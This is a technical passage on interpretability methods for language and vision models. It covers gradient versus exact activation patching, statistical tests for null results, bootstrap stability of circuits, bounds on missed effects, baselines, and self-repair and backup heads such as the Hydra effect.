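For GR00T, the gradient would have been a good substitute for exact patching. For π0.5, the gradient estimates were hardly related to the exact effects. The worst disagreements came from reversed directions in layers 2, 3, 5 and 14. The estimates there were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were roughly 0.05 to 0.35 in size and had the opposite sign. Someone with only the estimates would have concluded that these layers ignore direction words.

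Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation as the cause, but they didn't isolate it. The size of the patched unit doesn't explain the difference, because they patched whole-layer attention outputs in both models.

### When the exact effect is zero too

When saturation is involved, the network's output sometimes barely changes even under an exact patch, so the zero is not always an error of the gradient approximation. The table uses the sigmoid from before with three changes of score.

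| Attention score, clean → corrupted | Exact change in weight | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → −2 | −0.61 | −0.59 |
| 8 → −2 | −0.88 | −0.003 |
| 8 → 5 | −0.006 | −0.001 |

In the second row, the gradient estimate is wrong, and an exact patch would reveal the effect. In the third row, the estimate is nearly right. The corrupted key matches the query less well, but still well enough to get almost all of the attention, so at 3 logits per unit of attention, the exact effect is only 0.02 logits.

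A better approximation can't change the result in the third row. The experimenter needs a corrupted prompt that lowers the score further, or a clean prompt on which the head's attention is less one-sided.

### Patching a sample exactly

Researchers usually patch the highest-scoring components exactly and keep the gradient estimates for the rest. This shows whether the high scores are right, but it is a poor guide to whether the low ones are. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) tried to correct the remaining estimates by shifting them all by the median error of the top-scoring neurons. This made the estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled the average error for IOI in Gemma-2-9B.

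Sampling neurons across the full range of estimated effects worked much better. They sorted the neurons by estimated effect, divided them into eight equal groups, and patched the same number from each. Shifting the estimates for the unpatched neurons by the sample's median error reduced the average error in Gemma by 17–26%, compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the highest estimates. Patching 32 or 64 of a layer's 14,336 neurons was enough to get most of this improvement.

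But a shift that improves the typical estimate won't repair one large miss. In an illustration on GPT-2 by Zhang and colleagues, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and a small random sample could easily contain none of them. It therefore makes sense to start where large misses are most likely:

1. Take the queries and keys with low estimates and calculate how much patching each one would change the attention weights. Patch those with the largest changes exactly. GPT-2 small has 4,320 queries and keys in a 15-token sentence, few enough to patch them all.
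2. Patch whole layers and residual streams exactly, because there are few of them and the linear estimate is least trustworthy there.
3. Divide the remaining components into groups by estimated effect and patch some from each group, including the lowest. Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets to put a bound on the effects that the estimates missed.
4. Compare the exact effects with the estimates separately for each kind of component and each model. If a component with a near-zero estimate has an exact effect large enough to matter, patch the other low-scoring components of that kind exactly before reporting any of them as null.

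## Estimating how large an effect the experiment could have missed

An exact patch gives the true effect on one prompt pair, but researchers usually want to know the effect across a whole class of prompts and can only test a sample. The sample average can be near zero by chance. Even if the true average is zero, the component may have large effects on individual prompts. A null result should therefore include an estimate of the largest effect consistent with the data.

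### Not detected does not mean small

Suppose an experimenter noises a head on 100 prompt pairs. The mean effect is 0.01 logits, and the standard deviation across pairs is 0.4. The standard error of the mean is $0.4/\sqrt{100} = 0.04$, which gives a 95% interval of

$$0.01 \pm 1.98 \times 0.04 \approx -0.07 \text{ to } 0.09$$

The interval includes zero, so an ordinary significance test does not detect an effect, but the interval also includes 0.05 and 0.08. If the true average were 0.05, this experiment would detect it only about one time in four. The chance of detecting a true effect of a given size is the experiment's power, which here reaches 80% only for effects of about 0.11.

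Power drops further when the experimenter corrects for testing many components. Testing 144 heads at the usual 5% level would produce about seven false discoveries even if no head had any effect. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. An effect then has to be about 0.18 to have an 80% chance of detection, so false nulls become more common. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons as work statisticians could still do.

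The interval also assumes that the 100 pairs are independent. Suppose they come from five sentence templates, and the head's effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is then at least $0.2/\sqrt{5} = 0.09$, more than twice the original figure. Adding more pairs from the same templates would not bring it below 0.09.

### Testing whether an effect is small

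An equivalence test takes as its null hypothesis that the true effect is at least as large as a chosen margin, rather than that it is zero. With a margin of 0.1 logits, for example, the experimenter tries to reject both an effect of 0.1 or more and an effect of −0.1 or less, each at the 5% level. This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1.

In the example, the 90% interval runs from −0.056 to 0.076. The data therefore rule out average effects beyond ±0.1, but not all effects beyond ±0.05. The estimate of 0.01 is 2.25 standard errors below 0.1 (p = 0.013) but only one standard error below 0.05 (p = 0.16).

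Smaller margins require much more data. If the true average effect is zero, an equivalence test needs about 140 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 0.1, and about 550 at a margin of 0.05. With only 100 pairs, it would pass at a margin of 0.1 about 60% of the time, so failing the test is not evidence of an effect.

Not every test with this name reverses the burden of proof. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) test whether a circuit performs as well as the full model. They start by assuming that it does, meaning that it outscores the model on 40% to 60% of inputs. The circuit passes if the data fail to reject this assumption, so less data makes passing easier. A circuit that outscores the model on 5 of 20 sentences would pass (p is about 0.13), while one that does so on 50 of 200 would clearly fail.

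Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two came from models compiled from short programs, so the true circuits were known, and both passed. The four that researchers had found in trained models, including the IOI circuit, all failed. The failures are good evidence of a difference, but the passes are weaker evidence of equivalence. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the test misses a real difference.

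### Choosing the margin

Any component can be classed as unused if the margin is wide enough, so the experimenter should fix the margin before seeing the results. The right margin depends on the claim. For a claim about a single head in the IOI task, a margin of 0.1 logits is about 3% of the usual gap of 3.5. But 118 heads lie outside the published circuit, and if each could contribute 0.1, together they could contribute nearly 12 logits. To support a claim about all of them, the experimenter should use a much smaller margin for each head or patch the whole group together.

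*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* compares the accuracy lost by removing one block with the accuracy lost to a random disturbance of the same size. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention layers with Mamba layers, which scan the patches of an image in sequence. The researchers set the margin at 0.10 percentage points after a pilot and before the main runs, and they give reasons for this choice.

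They justify the margin in two ways. The damage from different random disturbances of the same block has a standard deviation of 0.03–0.08 points. The margin is also 30% of the average damage from removing one block in the smallest MambaVision model, which is 0.34 points. They also wanted to know how much the effects vary between training runs, but the developers had released only one trained model of each size.

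In response to review, the researchers added a second margin, defined relative to the damage. They advise treating results based on it as descriptive.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a component contributes 0.5 logits on 4% of prompts and nothing on the rest, so its average effect is 0.02 logits. If other variation has a standard deviation of 0.4, detecting that average with 80% power would take about 3,300 prompt pairs. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 could easily pass, and its conclusion about the average would be correct. But with 25 pairs from the prompts where the component acts, the effect would be about six standard errors from zero.

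Kramár and colleagues found that a few components in their IOI experiments responded only to a particular name, so averaging over sentences with different names made those components look unimportant.

Effects with opposite signs can also cancel. For example, a head might add 0.4 to the logit of whichever name comes first. In "Mary and John … John", the first name is the right answer, so the head helps by 0.4. In "John and Mary … John", it hurts by 0.4. If the sentences are split evenly between the two orders, the average effect is zero and the standard deviation is 0.4, almost the same as in the example of 100 pairs.

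In exact patching, the standard deviation reflects real differences between prompt pairs, because patching the same pair twice gives the same result apart from rounding. A component with no effect on any of the prompts would have a standard deviation of zero. If the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.4, the component changes the logit difference by about 0.4 on a typical pair, but the increases and decreases nearly cancel when averaged.

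The simplest remedy is to plot the effects for all the prompts and read the sentences with the largest ones. Kramár and colleagues also define a cancellation ratio. With $I_k$ for the effect on prompt pair $k$,

$$\text{cancellation ratio} = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_k I_k\right|}{\sum_k |I_k|}$$

The ratio is 0 when all effects have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely. They report that effects often cancel across prompts, which is why they average the absolute values of their estimates. The ratio would be 1 for the head that promotes the first name. It would be 0 for the component that acts on 4% of prompts, so it doesn't reveal rare effects.

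An average of absolute values can't be negative, so random variation alone makes it positive. If effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4, their mean absolute value is about 0.32. Some of that variation may be incidental, since almost any change to an activation disturbs the output a little. The experimenter therefore needs a baseline, such as the mean absolute effect of adding a random vector of the same length as the change the patch made. A mean of 0.32 is unremarkable if the baseline is 0.30, but if the baseline is 0.05, the component has effects on many prompts that cancelled out in the signed average.

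Dividing the prompts into subgroups can show what the component does. For IOI, name order and sentence template are natural choices. The experimenter should fix the subgroups in advance, because testing 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false discovery. If the experimenter notices a pattern only after looking at the data, they can test it on new prompts.

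### Resampling the prompts

Variation between prompts also affects which components end up in a circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a patching effect as a random variable that depends on which clean and corrupted prompts the experimenter draws. They patched every connection in GPT-2 small on each IOI input separately, without gradient approximation, and found that the effects varied greatly between inputs of the same kind. Approximation error therefore did not cause this variation.

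They then measured its consequences with the bootstrap, which creates new datasets of the original size by drawing from the original prompts with replacement, so that some prompts repeat and others are left out. They searched for a circuit in each of 100 such datasets. The full study covered IOI, subject-verb agreement and the year task, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They also varied the wording, the corruption and the search settings. Circuits differed substantially under nearly all of these changes, and estimating effects with gradients added to the variation already present in the exact effects.

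The head from the 100-pair example had an average effect of 0.01, so a search that keeps only components with average effects larger than 0.05 in either direction would leave it out of the circuit. But because the standard error is 0.04, the head would enter the circuit in about 23 of 100 resampled datasets. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely bootstrapping and reporting stability. For a null result, the experimenter can report how often the omitted component enters the circuit across resampled datasets.

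The bootstrap can't correct for prompts that are missing from the original data. If every sentence has the names in the same order, every resampled dataset will too.

### Bounding the effects of components nobody patched

Even with AtP\*, the corrected gradient method, researchers don't patch most components in a large model exactly. Kramár and colleagues provide a diagnostic that puts an upper bound on these components' effects.

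Like an equivalence test, the diagnostic reverses the usual null hypothesis. It assumes that a missed component has an average effect of at least $\theta$, and tries to reject this assumption by patching random subsets:

1. Choose a random subset of the components, giving each the same small chance of inclusion. Kramár and colleagues used 1% or 3%.
2. Noise the whole subset at once and record the change in the score. Repeat this many times with new subsets, drawing a new prompt pair each time if there are several.
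3. For each component, calculate the average change over the subsets that included it, $\bar{i}_+$, and over those that did not, $\bar{i}_-$. Other components are equally likely to be in either group, so the difference estimates this component's own effect.
4. Calculate the test statistic below, where $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the standard deviations of the two groups and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of subsets in them.

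$$t = \frac{\theta - \left|\bar{i}_+ - \bar{i}_-\right|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/n_+ + s_-^2/n_-}}$$

A large $t$ means that the estimated effect is so far below $\theta$ that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The diagnostic uses the largest p-value among the remaining components to cover them all at once. The upper bound is the lowest $\theta$ that it can still reject.

Suppose the experimenter patches 10,000 subsets and each component has a 3% chance of inclusion, so it is in about 300 of them. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of each difference is about 0.029. For a component with an estimated effect of 0.02, testing $\theta = 0.1$ gives a $t$ of 2.7, which is enough to reject an effect that large (p is about 0.003). But with a million components, the largest difference expected by chance is about five standard errors, or 0.15. The 99% bound for the whole set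 would then be a little above 0.2. Getting this bound takes 10,000 patched runs, while patching every component separately would take a million.

Kramár and colleagues tried this diagnostic on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. They counted any component outside the top 1,024 AtP\* estimates as potentially missed, and calculated bounds at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9% for increasing numbers of subsets. They then compared these bounds with the exact effects, first for a single prompt pair and then for a set of many prompt pairs. For the single pair, AtP\* had missed a relatively large effect, and the bound fell to about that size fairly early. For the larger set, AtP\* had missed no large effect, and the bound kept falling as they added data. The diagnostic also took much less compute per prompt pair on the larger set than patching the top 1,024 components exactly.

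When an experiment uses many prompt pairs, even a low upper bound applies only to the size of the average effect, so it doesn't exclude rare effects or effects that cancel across prompts.

The method also assumes that the effects of the components in a subset roughly add up. Kramár and colleagues analyze what happens if pairs of components interact. With $p$ for the chance of inclusion, $I_n$ for the component's own effect and $\sigma_{nm}$ for its interaction with component $m$, the expected difference between the two groups is

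$$I_n + p \sum_{m \neq n} \sigma_{nm}$$

Redundancy violates the assumption. If either A or B is enough for a score of 3, as in the earlier example, noising one has no effect but noising both removes 3, so their interaction is 3. With a 3% chance of inclusion, the diagnostic would estimate an effect of 0.03 × 3 = 0.09 for each. A bound of 0.2 on their individual effects would be correct, even though noising both removes the whole behaviour.

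Interactions can also make the bound wrong. If a component's interactions with all the others exactly cancel its own effect, its estimated effect is zero.

### Positive controls

A positive control is an experiment that should produce an effect, such as noising L8H6 in the IOI task. But L8H6's effect of 1.2 logits is easy to detect, so detecting it doesn't show that the experiment could detect an effect of 0.1 logits.

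The experimenter can test whether her setup detects small effects by adding one of known size. In the clean run, she adds a small vector to the head's output that raises the logit difference by 0.1. She leaves the corrupted run unchanged. Noising the head should now remove the extra 0.1 along with whatever the head contributed before. If the measured effect doesn't rise by 0.1, she may have patched the wrong position or made an error in the code.

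Planting a signal also checks the statistics. With 100 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.4, an experiment should detect an average effect of 0.1 about 70% of the time. A researcher can plant a larger signal on only 4% of the prompts to test whether the analysis would detect a rare function.

Mamba layers adjust some of their parameters to the input. In the MambaVision study, the researchers replaced these parameters with fixed averages. Doing this in any single layer of the smallest image classifier lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 percentage points. As a control, to check that their code could reveal a larger effect, they applied it to a small Mamba language model that copied random sequences of tokens, a task that requires input-dependent parameters. Freezing some of the parameters reduced copying accuracy from 19% to zero.

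A fault in the code is therefore unlikely to explain the small effects. But the control froze all 24 layers of the language model at once, so it doesn't show how well the method detects one layer's contribution. When the researchers froze all six Mamba layers of the image classifier together, the drop in performance grew to 1.14 points.

### Baselines of the same size

The damage from a patch depends partly on how far it moves the residual stream and how sensitive the network is at that point. Comparing it with a baseline patch of the same size separates these factors from the effect of removing information.

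The MambaVision study replaces a block's output with its average over reference images, which changes the residual stream by some vector. For the baseline, the researchers add the same vector with its coordinates shuffled, which keeps its length but destroys its relation to what the block computed. They subtract the damage caused by the shuffled vector from the damage caused by the real replacement, so a positive difference means that the block's content matters.

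The test used 50,000 images. It was also applied to two classifiers that use only attention, to check that it can detect a difference. The table gives the results in percentage points of accuracy.

| Model | Average damage from removing one block | Blocks with a significant difference | Largest difference, either sign | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
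| Swin-T | 1.66 | 8 of 12 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 7 of 12 | 8.75 | −0.11 |

For MambaVision-T, the 90% interval for the average difference runs from −0.044 to 0.016, well inside the margin of 0.10. Removing the block that seemed most important caused a drop of 1.13 points, but shuffled disturbances caused an average drop of 1.29, so the block's high rank mostly reflects its sensitive position in the network. These results don't show that the blocks are unused, because removing all six attention blocks together caused a drop of 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their individual effects.

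An average over blocks can mislead because differences with opposite signs cancel. Swin-T's average difference is also small, although most of its blocks have significant differences. The differences in MambaVision-T are small partly because there was little damage to explain. The study therefore subtracts the part of the squared difference that sampling noise would produce, then divides the typical difference by the typical damage. This ratio is 0.20 for MambaVision-T and 0.24 for Swin-T, so the two models are similar relative to the damage. For the largest MambaVision model, the ratio is 0.25, but noise alone would give 0.32 without the correction, so the researchers can't distinguish that value from noise.

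Baseline measurements also need to be repeated. With one shuffle, removing Swin-T's first block seemed to do 1.65 points more damage than the baseline. Averaging over ten shuffles reduced the difference to 0.32 points.

A baseline that patches in shuffled vectors helps to interpret a null patching effect. If the shuffled vectors also have no effect, the patch may have been too small or the network may be insensitive at that point, so the null result is weak evidence about what information the component carries. If the shuffled vectors do substantial damage while the real patch does none, the network is sensitive to changes of that size but apparently not to the difference between these two prompts.

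Random components can also serve as a baseline. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studies how Gemma-2-2B completes patterns such as A-B-A from examples. Patching 16 heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with none raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, while patching random heads from outside the circuit left it below 1%. Because the same experiment can produce an effect, the null result for the random heads is more credible. But accuracy changes only when the model's answers change, so patching the random heads could still have shifted the logits.

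Shi and colleagues use random connections to look for unnecessary parts of a circuit. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its connections and record how much the score changes. For IOI, they repeat this 10,000 times. They then test the hypothesis that removing a given circuit connection changes the score more than at least 90% of these random removals do. If the data reject this hypothesis, they call the connection unnecessary. By gradually removing the connections with the smallest effects, they could cut about 20% of the IOI circuit and half of the year-task circuit, and each circuit still matched the full model almost as well as before.

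This method works only if the random paths are unnecessary, and when removing them has very little effect, even trivial effects stand out. In a circuit for completing Python documentation, removing random connections barely changed the score. Every real connection passed the test, yet Shi and colleagues could still remove some of them without affecting how well the circuit matched the model. Researchers who compare a connection with random ones therefore still need to choose a margin.

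## How other components compensate for the one removed

A component can supply the right answer on an ordinary run and still have a patching effect of zero if the rest of the network compensates for its loss. This can happen even in an experiment that passes all the earlier checks. The network can compensate in several ways, which lead to different conclusions about what the component was doing.

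Mueller explains two of them with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so removing one throw at a time makes both look irrelevant. This is called overdetermination, where two sufficient causes are active at once.

Now suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle before Billy's rock gets there. If she hadn't thrown it, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle instead. In this kind of case, called preemption, the backup cause has an effect only when the main one is missing.

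Some components counteract others, which can also hide the effect of removing one. For example, a component may lower a name's score after an earlier head has raised it. If an experimenter removes the earlier head, the later component subtracts less, and the score partly recovers.

The table shows how each mechanism could hide the removal of a component A when the clean score is 3.

| Mechanism | Clean run | After removing A |
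|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | A and B both signal the answer, and either is enough for a score of 3 | B still signals it, and the score is 3 |
| Preemption | A writes 3 and B writes 0 | B writes 3, and the score is 3 |
| Release of opposition | A writes 3, C writes −3 and other components write 3 | C writes 0, and the score is 3 |

A's patching effect is zero in every row, but A has a different role in each. In preemption, A supplies the whole score on the clean run. With a fully opposing component, A and C cancel each other out, and the score would still be 3 if both were removed.

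McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write preemption and opposition as toy formulas. Let $u$ be what A normally writes, $x$ what it writes in the run under test, and $f$ the response of a later component:

$$f = -x \;\;\text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \;\;\text{(self-repair)}$$

Researchers still disagree about whether the linear erasure formula or the on-off self-repair formula better describes real backup components.

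Mueller says that simple ablation reveals the main cause in preemption and misses only the backup. That is true if the backup compensates only partly. If it compensates fully, as in the story and the table, removing A doesn't change the output, so the experimenter misses both A and B. To detect them, she would have to look inside the network, where removing A raises B's output from 0 to 3.

### Whether overdetermination occurs in language models

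Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. That effect disappears only if something caps the total contribution.

He describes how a cap could arise. One neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a third neuron that predicts country names. If either detector alone raises the third neuron's activation to 3.0, and both together raise it only to 3.1, then patching either detector on texts about political geography lowers the activation by just 0.1, which looks negligible. Patching each detector on texts about its subject alone would reveal its effect.

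Wang and colleagues think gradient descent is unlikely to select perfectly redundant modules, but they expect more redundancy when an experiment covers only a narrow part of what the model learned, as an IOI experiment does.

Later evidence is only suggestive. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies a language model whose feed-forward layers consist of logic-like units. Ablating a single unit that separates function words from content words changes the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (the unit of log probability with natural logarithms). Ablating a whole block does more damage than the separate effects of its units would suggest. The paper attributes the null results to redundancy and recommends ablating the direction that the units share. But the architecture is custom, and the joint result would look the same if some units acted only as backups for others.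 Removing MambaVision's attention blocks together also did far more damage than removing them separately, and that result is ambiguous for the same reason.

### The discovery of the backup heads

The evidence for preemption is much stronger and first came from work on the IOI circuit. Most groups in the circuit contained several similar heads, so Wang and colleagues knocked out all three known name movers at once to check for others they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 logits.

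"Interpretability in the Wild" then used path patching to search the model, with its name mover heads knocked out, for other heads that directly affect the output. Path patching replaces a head's contribution only along chosen routes, in this case those that reach the logits without passing through another head. The paper called the eight heads with the largest direct effects backup name movers.

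Ablating single heads in the intact model mostly fails to identify these backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the name movers in two ways, by the effect of ablating each head in the intact model and by how much that effect grows once the name movers are removed. Each ranking is scored by the probability that it places a random backup head above a random other head, so guessing would score 0.5. The intact-model ranking scores 0.60 and the growth ranking scores 0.94. The 0.60 is more informative about null results, while the 0.94 partly reflects how the backups were chosen, since Wang and colleagues selected all eight by their behaviour after the same knockout.

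Knocking out the name movers activates the backup heads, but it also helps preserve the margin by weakening the negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10. These heads normally attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. *Copy Suppression* (2023) replaced the part of their input that comes from the name movers with values from sentences with three unrelated names. L10H7 then gave "Mary" only 0.08 more attention than the first "John", and for L11H10 the gap was 0.0006. Because the heads attended almost equally to the two names, they no longer pushed "Mary" down relative to "John".

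### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this compensation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favors networks that still work without those parts. But McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Dropout may still encourage backups in GPT-2, but models can develop them without it.

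McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For the direct effect, they used the model's final step to convert the layer's output straight to logits, with every other layer unchanged. For the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with values from 15 other prompts in turn and let the later layers respond. The score was the logit of the model's top token minus the average logit.

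For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect, even though the total effect also includes any disruption that removing a layer causes in the layers that depend on it.

"The Hydra Effect" measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after an ablation. For example, when attention layer 18 was ablated, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. It also found that many late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top token, and lower it less after the ablation.

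Compensation was strongest when a middle layer was ablated. Changes in later attention layers and in the MLP layers that oppose the top token together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 2 logits would have a patching effect of only 0.6. Ablating early layers mostly changed the contributions of later attention layers, while at layer 23 of 32 almost all the compensation came from the MLP layers.

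It isn't obvious why a model would learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, which would make backups useful.

### Computing self-repair for a single head

Whole layers are large, so the compensation might have been a reaction to unusually severe damage. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads in several model families, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text per model. They replaced each head's output with the same head's output on unrelated text.

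Their measure of self-repair is the difference between the contribution that the ablation removed and the loss that reached the output:

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect removed} - \text{fall in the logit}$$

If a head adds 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Negative self-repair for a helpful head means the ablation also made later components work less well.

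"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair when many later-layer heads were ablated, in every model family tested. The repair was usually incomplete and varied too much to summarize with a single percentage. In Pythia-410M, the model appeared to compensate well on average for the loss of two heads, but the amount differed greatly from token to token. For another head, the effect of ablation had no clear relation to the head's direct effect. On some tokens the repair was larger than the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

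One cause is the final normalization of the residual stream, just before the model computes its logits. Removing a head's output often shortens the stream, because the output tends to point the same way as the rest of it. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. With $S$ and $S'$ for the divisor before and after the ablation, and no response from any other component,

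$$\text{change in logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) \times \text{logit} \;-\; \frac{S}{S'} \times \text{direct effect removed}$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes the stream 2% shorter, so that $S/S'$ is about 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$ instead of $-0.5$. Normalization offsets nearly 0.3 logits of the loss, even though no other component's output has changed.

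The same 2% increase adds only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.5, so normalization should hide much less of a component's effect in an IOI experiment that uses the logit difference than in one that uses the raw logit of the correct name.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization contributes around 30%, but they describe this figure both as a share of the head's direct effect and as a share of the self-repair. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 logits and a repair of 0.3, that would be 0.15 or 0.09 logits, respectively. They treat the figure as a rough indication, partly because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it.

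The type of ablation also affects the result. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit, although the head's direct effect was positive. Only normalization comes after that head, so the increase can't have come from a backup component. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor fixed.

Another cause of self-repair is a set of neurons that partly cancel the head's output. If a head adds 1 logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, their net effect is 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the output falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the measured self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

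A few neurons often account for much of this repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, yet for one head the most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons contribute most varies between prompts. For one Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the top ten repairing neurons on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. Many other neurons changed slightly, some in each direction, and these changes largely cancelled out.

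Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. They speculate that part of it is explained by what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer reduces whatever error remains in the prediction, so a later head does a task only if no earlier head has done it. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names, which supports the hypothesis. But they note that induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to have backups of this kind.

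### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair has one main explanation: later components respond in proportion to a signal on every run, including undamaged ones. On this account, an ablation changes the response by changing the signal, without switching on any new mechanism.

One study asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, setting one or two neurons to their values from the partner statement removed 53–57% of the total margin between right and wrong answers.

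A single ablation can't distinguish a switch from a proportional response, because it gives only one point on the curve. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the core's value gradually. Let $a$ be the core's value on the statement under test and $a'$ its value on the partner. With $m$ for their midpoint, $\Delta = a' - a$ for their difference, and $v$ for the value the experimenter puts in, the dose is

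$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 is the clean value, and a dose of −1 is the partner's value. A dose of 0 is the midpoint between them, where the signal no longer favours either answer. Noising the core with the partner statement therefore sets the dose to −1.

Zero and mean ablation also correspond to doses, but the experimenter doesn't choose those doses. Suppose a neuron has these values on four pairs of statements, with an overall average of 5.

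| Clean value | Partner's value | Midpoint | Dose from mean ablation | Dose from zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | −4 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 0 | −1.7 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 | −1 | −3.5 |

Mean ablation removes the signal completely only for the pair with 8 and 2, and it leaves half the signal for the pair with 6 and 2. If swapping in the partner's value for that second pair would have an effect of 4 logits and the response is linear, mean ablation has an effect of 1. For the pair with 5 and 3, the average equals the clean value, so the effect is exactly zero. For the pair with 9 and 5, the ablation reverses the signal. The average dose is close to zero, as Ahmad and colleagues expect when the data is balanced, but the individual doses vary from pair to pair. Zero ablation overshoots the partner's value in every row.

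For each dose, they patched a later neuron or direction, $r$, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. This is the contribution of $r$ at that dose, and they found that it roughly follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes independently of the core, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly $r$ responds to the core's signal. The component $r$ is a counterweight if $\gamma_r$ is negative, because it then contributes more as the signal weakens, and a relay if $\gamma_r$ is positive. One Gemma neuron's contribution to the margin rose from −2.1 on the clean run to +3.9 as the dose fell.

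Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. The abstract describes all 68 as following the linear law, but a reliable slope shows only that a direction responds. The evidence for a straight line comes from a separate test, in which Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contribution at 0.5 and −0.5. The line's predictions were typically off by 9% of the range of the direction's response. They acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well.

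They also found signs of this connection in the models' fixed weights. A direction's slope tends to be larger when the weights it uses to read the residual stream more closely match the vector that the core writes. The rank correlations between this match and the slope range from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This supports their claim that the response is already in place before any ablation. But the match correlates about equally well with a direction's contribution on the clean run, so it is not specific to compensation.

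### Where the explanations conflict

Under the linear law, a backup can still appear to contribute nothing until the main component fails. If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.5, the direction contributes 0 on the clean run, 0.5 when the core's signal is gone, and 1.0 when it is reversed. An experimenter who compared only the clean run with one ablation would see a component switch on. The law requires the response to grow steadily instead of starting at a threshold, but it doesn't require every backup to lower the right answer's score on the clean run.

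Ahmad and colleagues extended the test to the IOI circuit. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. This fits Wang and colleagues' earlier observation that four of the backup heads already behaved much like name movers before the knockout, so these heads were never entirely idle. The backup head L9H0, with its noising effect of −0.024, slightly lowers the margin on clean runs. Merely ceasing to lower it could restore only about 0.024 logits, so to be a useful backup the head has to start raising the margin.

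The disagreement over normalization arises partly because the experiments differed. Ahmad and colleagues report that renormalization explains at most 4.5% of the responses they audited, using 50 pairs of statements per model. They replaced the values of one or two neurons with values from a nearly identical sentence, which does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's whole output with one from unrelated text and scored a raw logit, and both choices leave more for normalization to compensate for. The 4.5% figure is good evidence that normalization did not cause the response in the true/false task, but it doesn't refute the larger figure for ordinary text.

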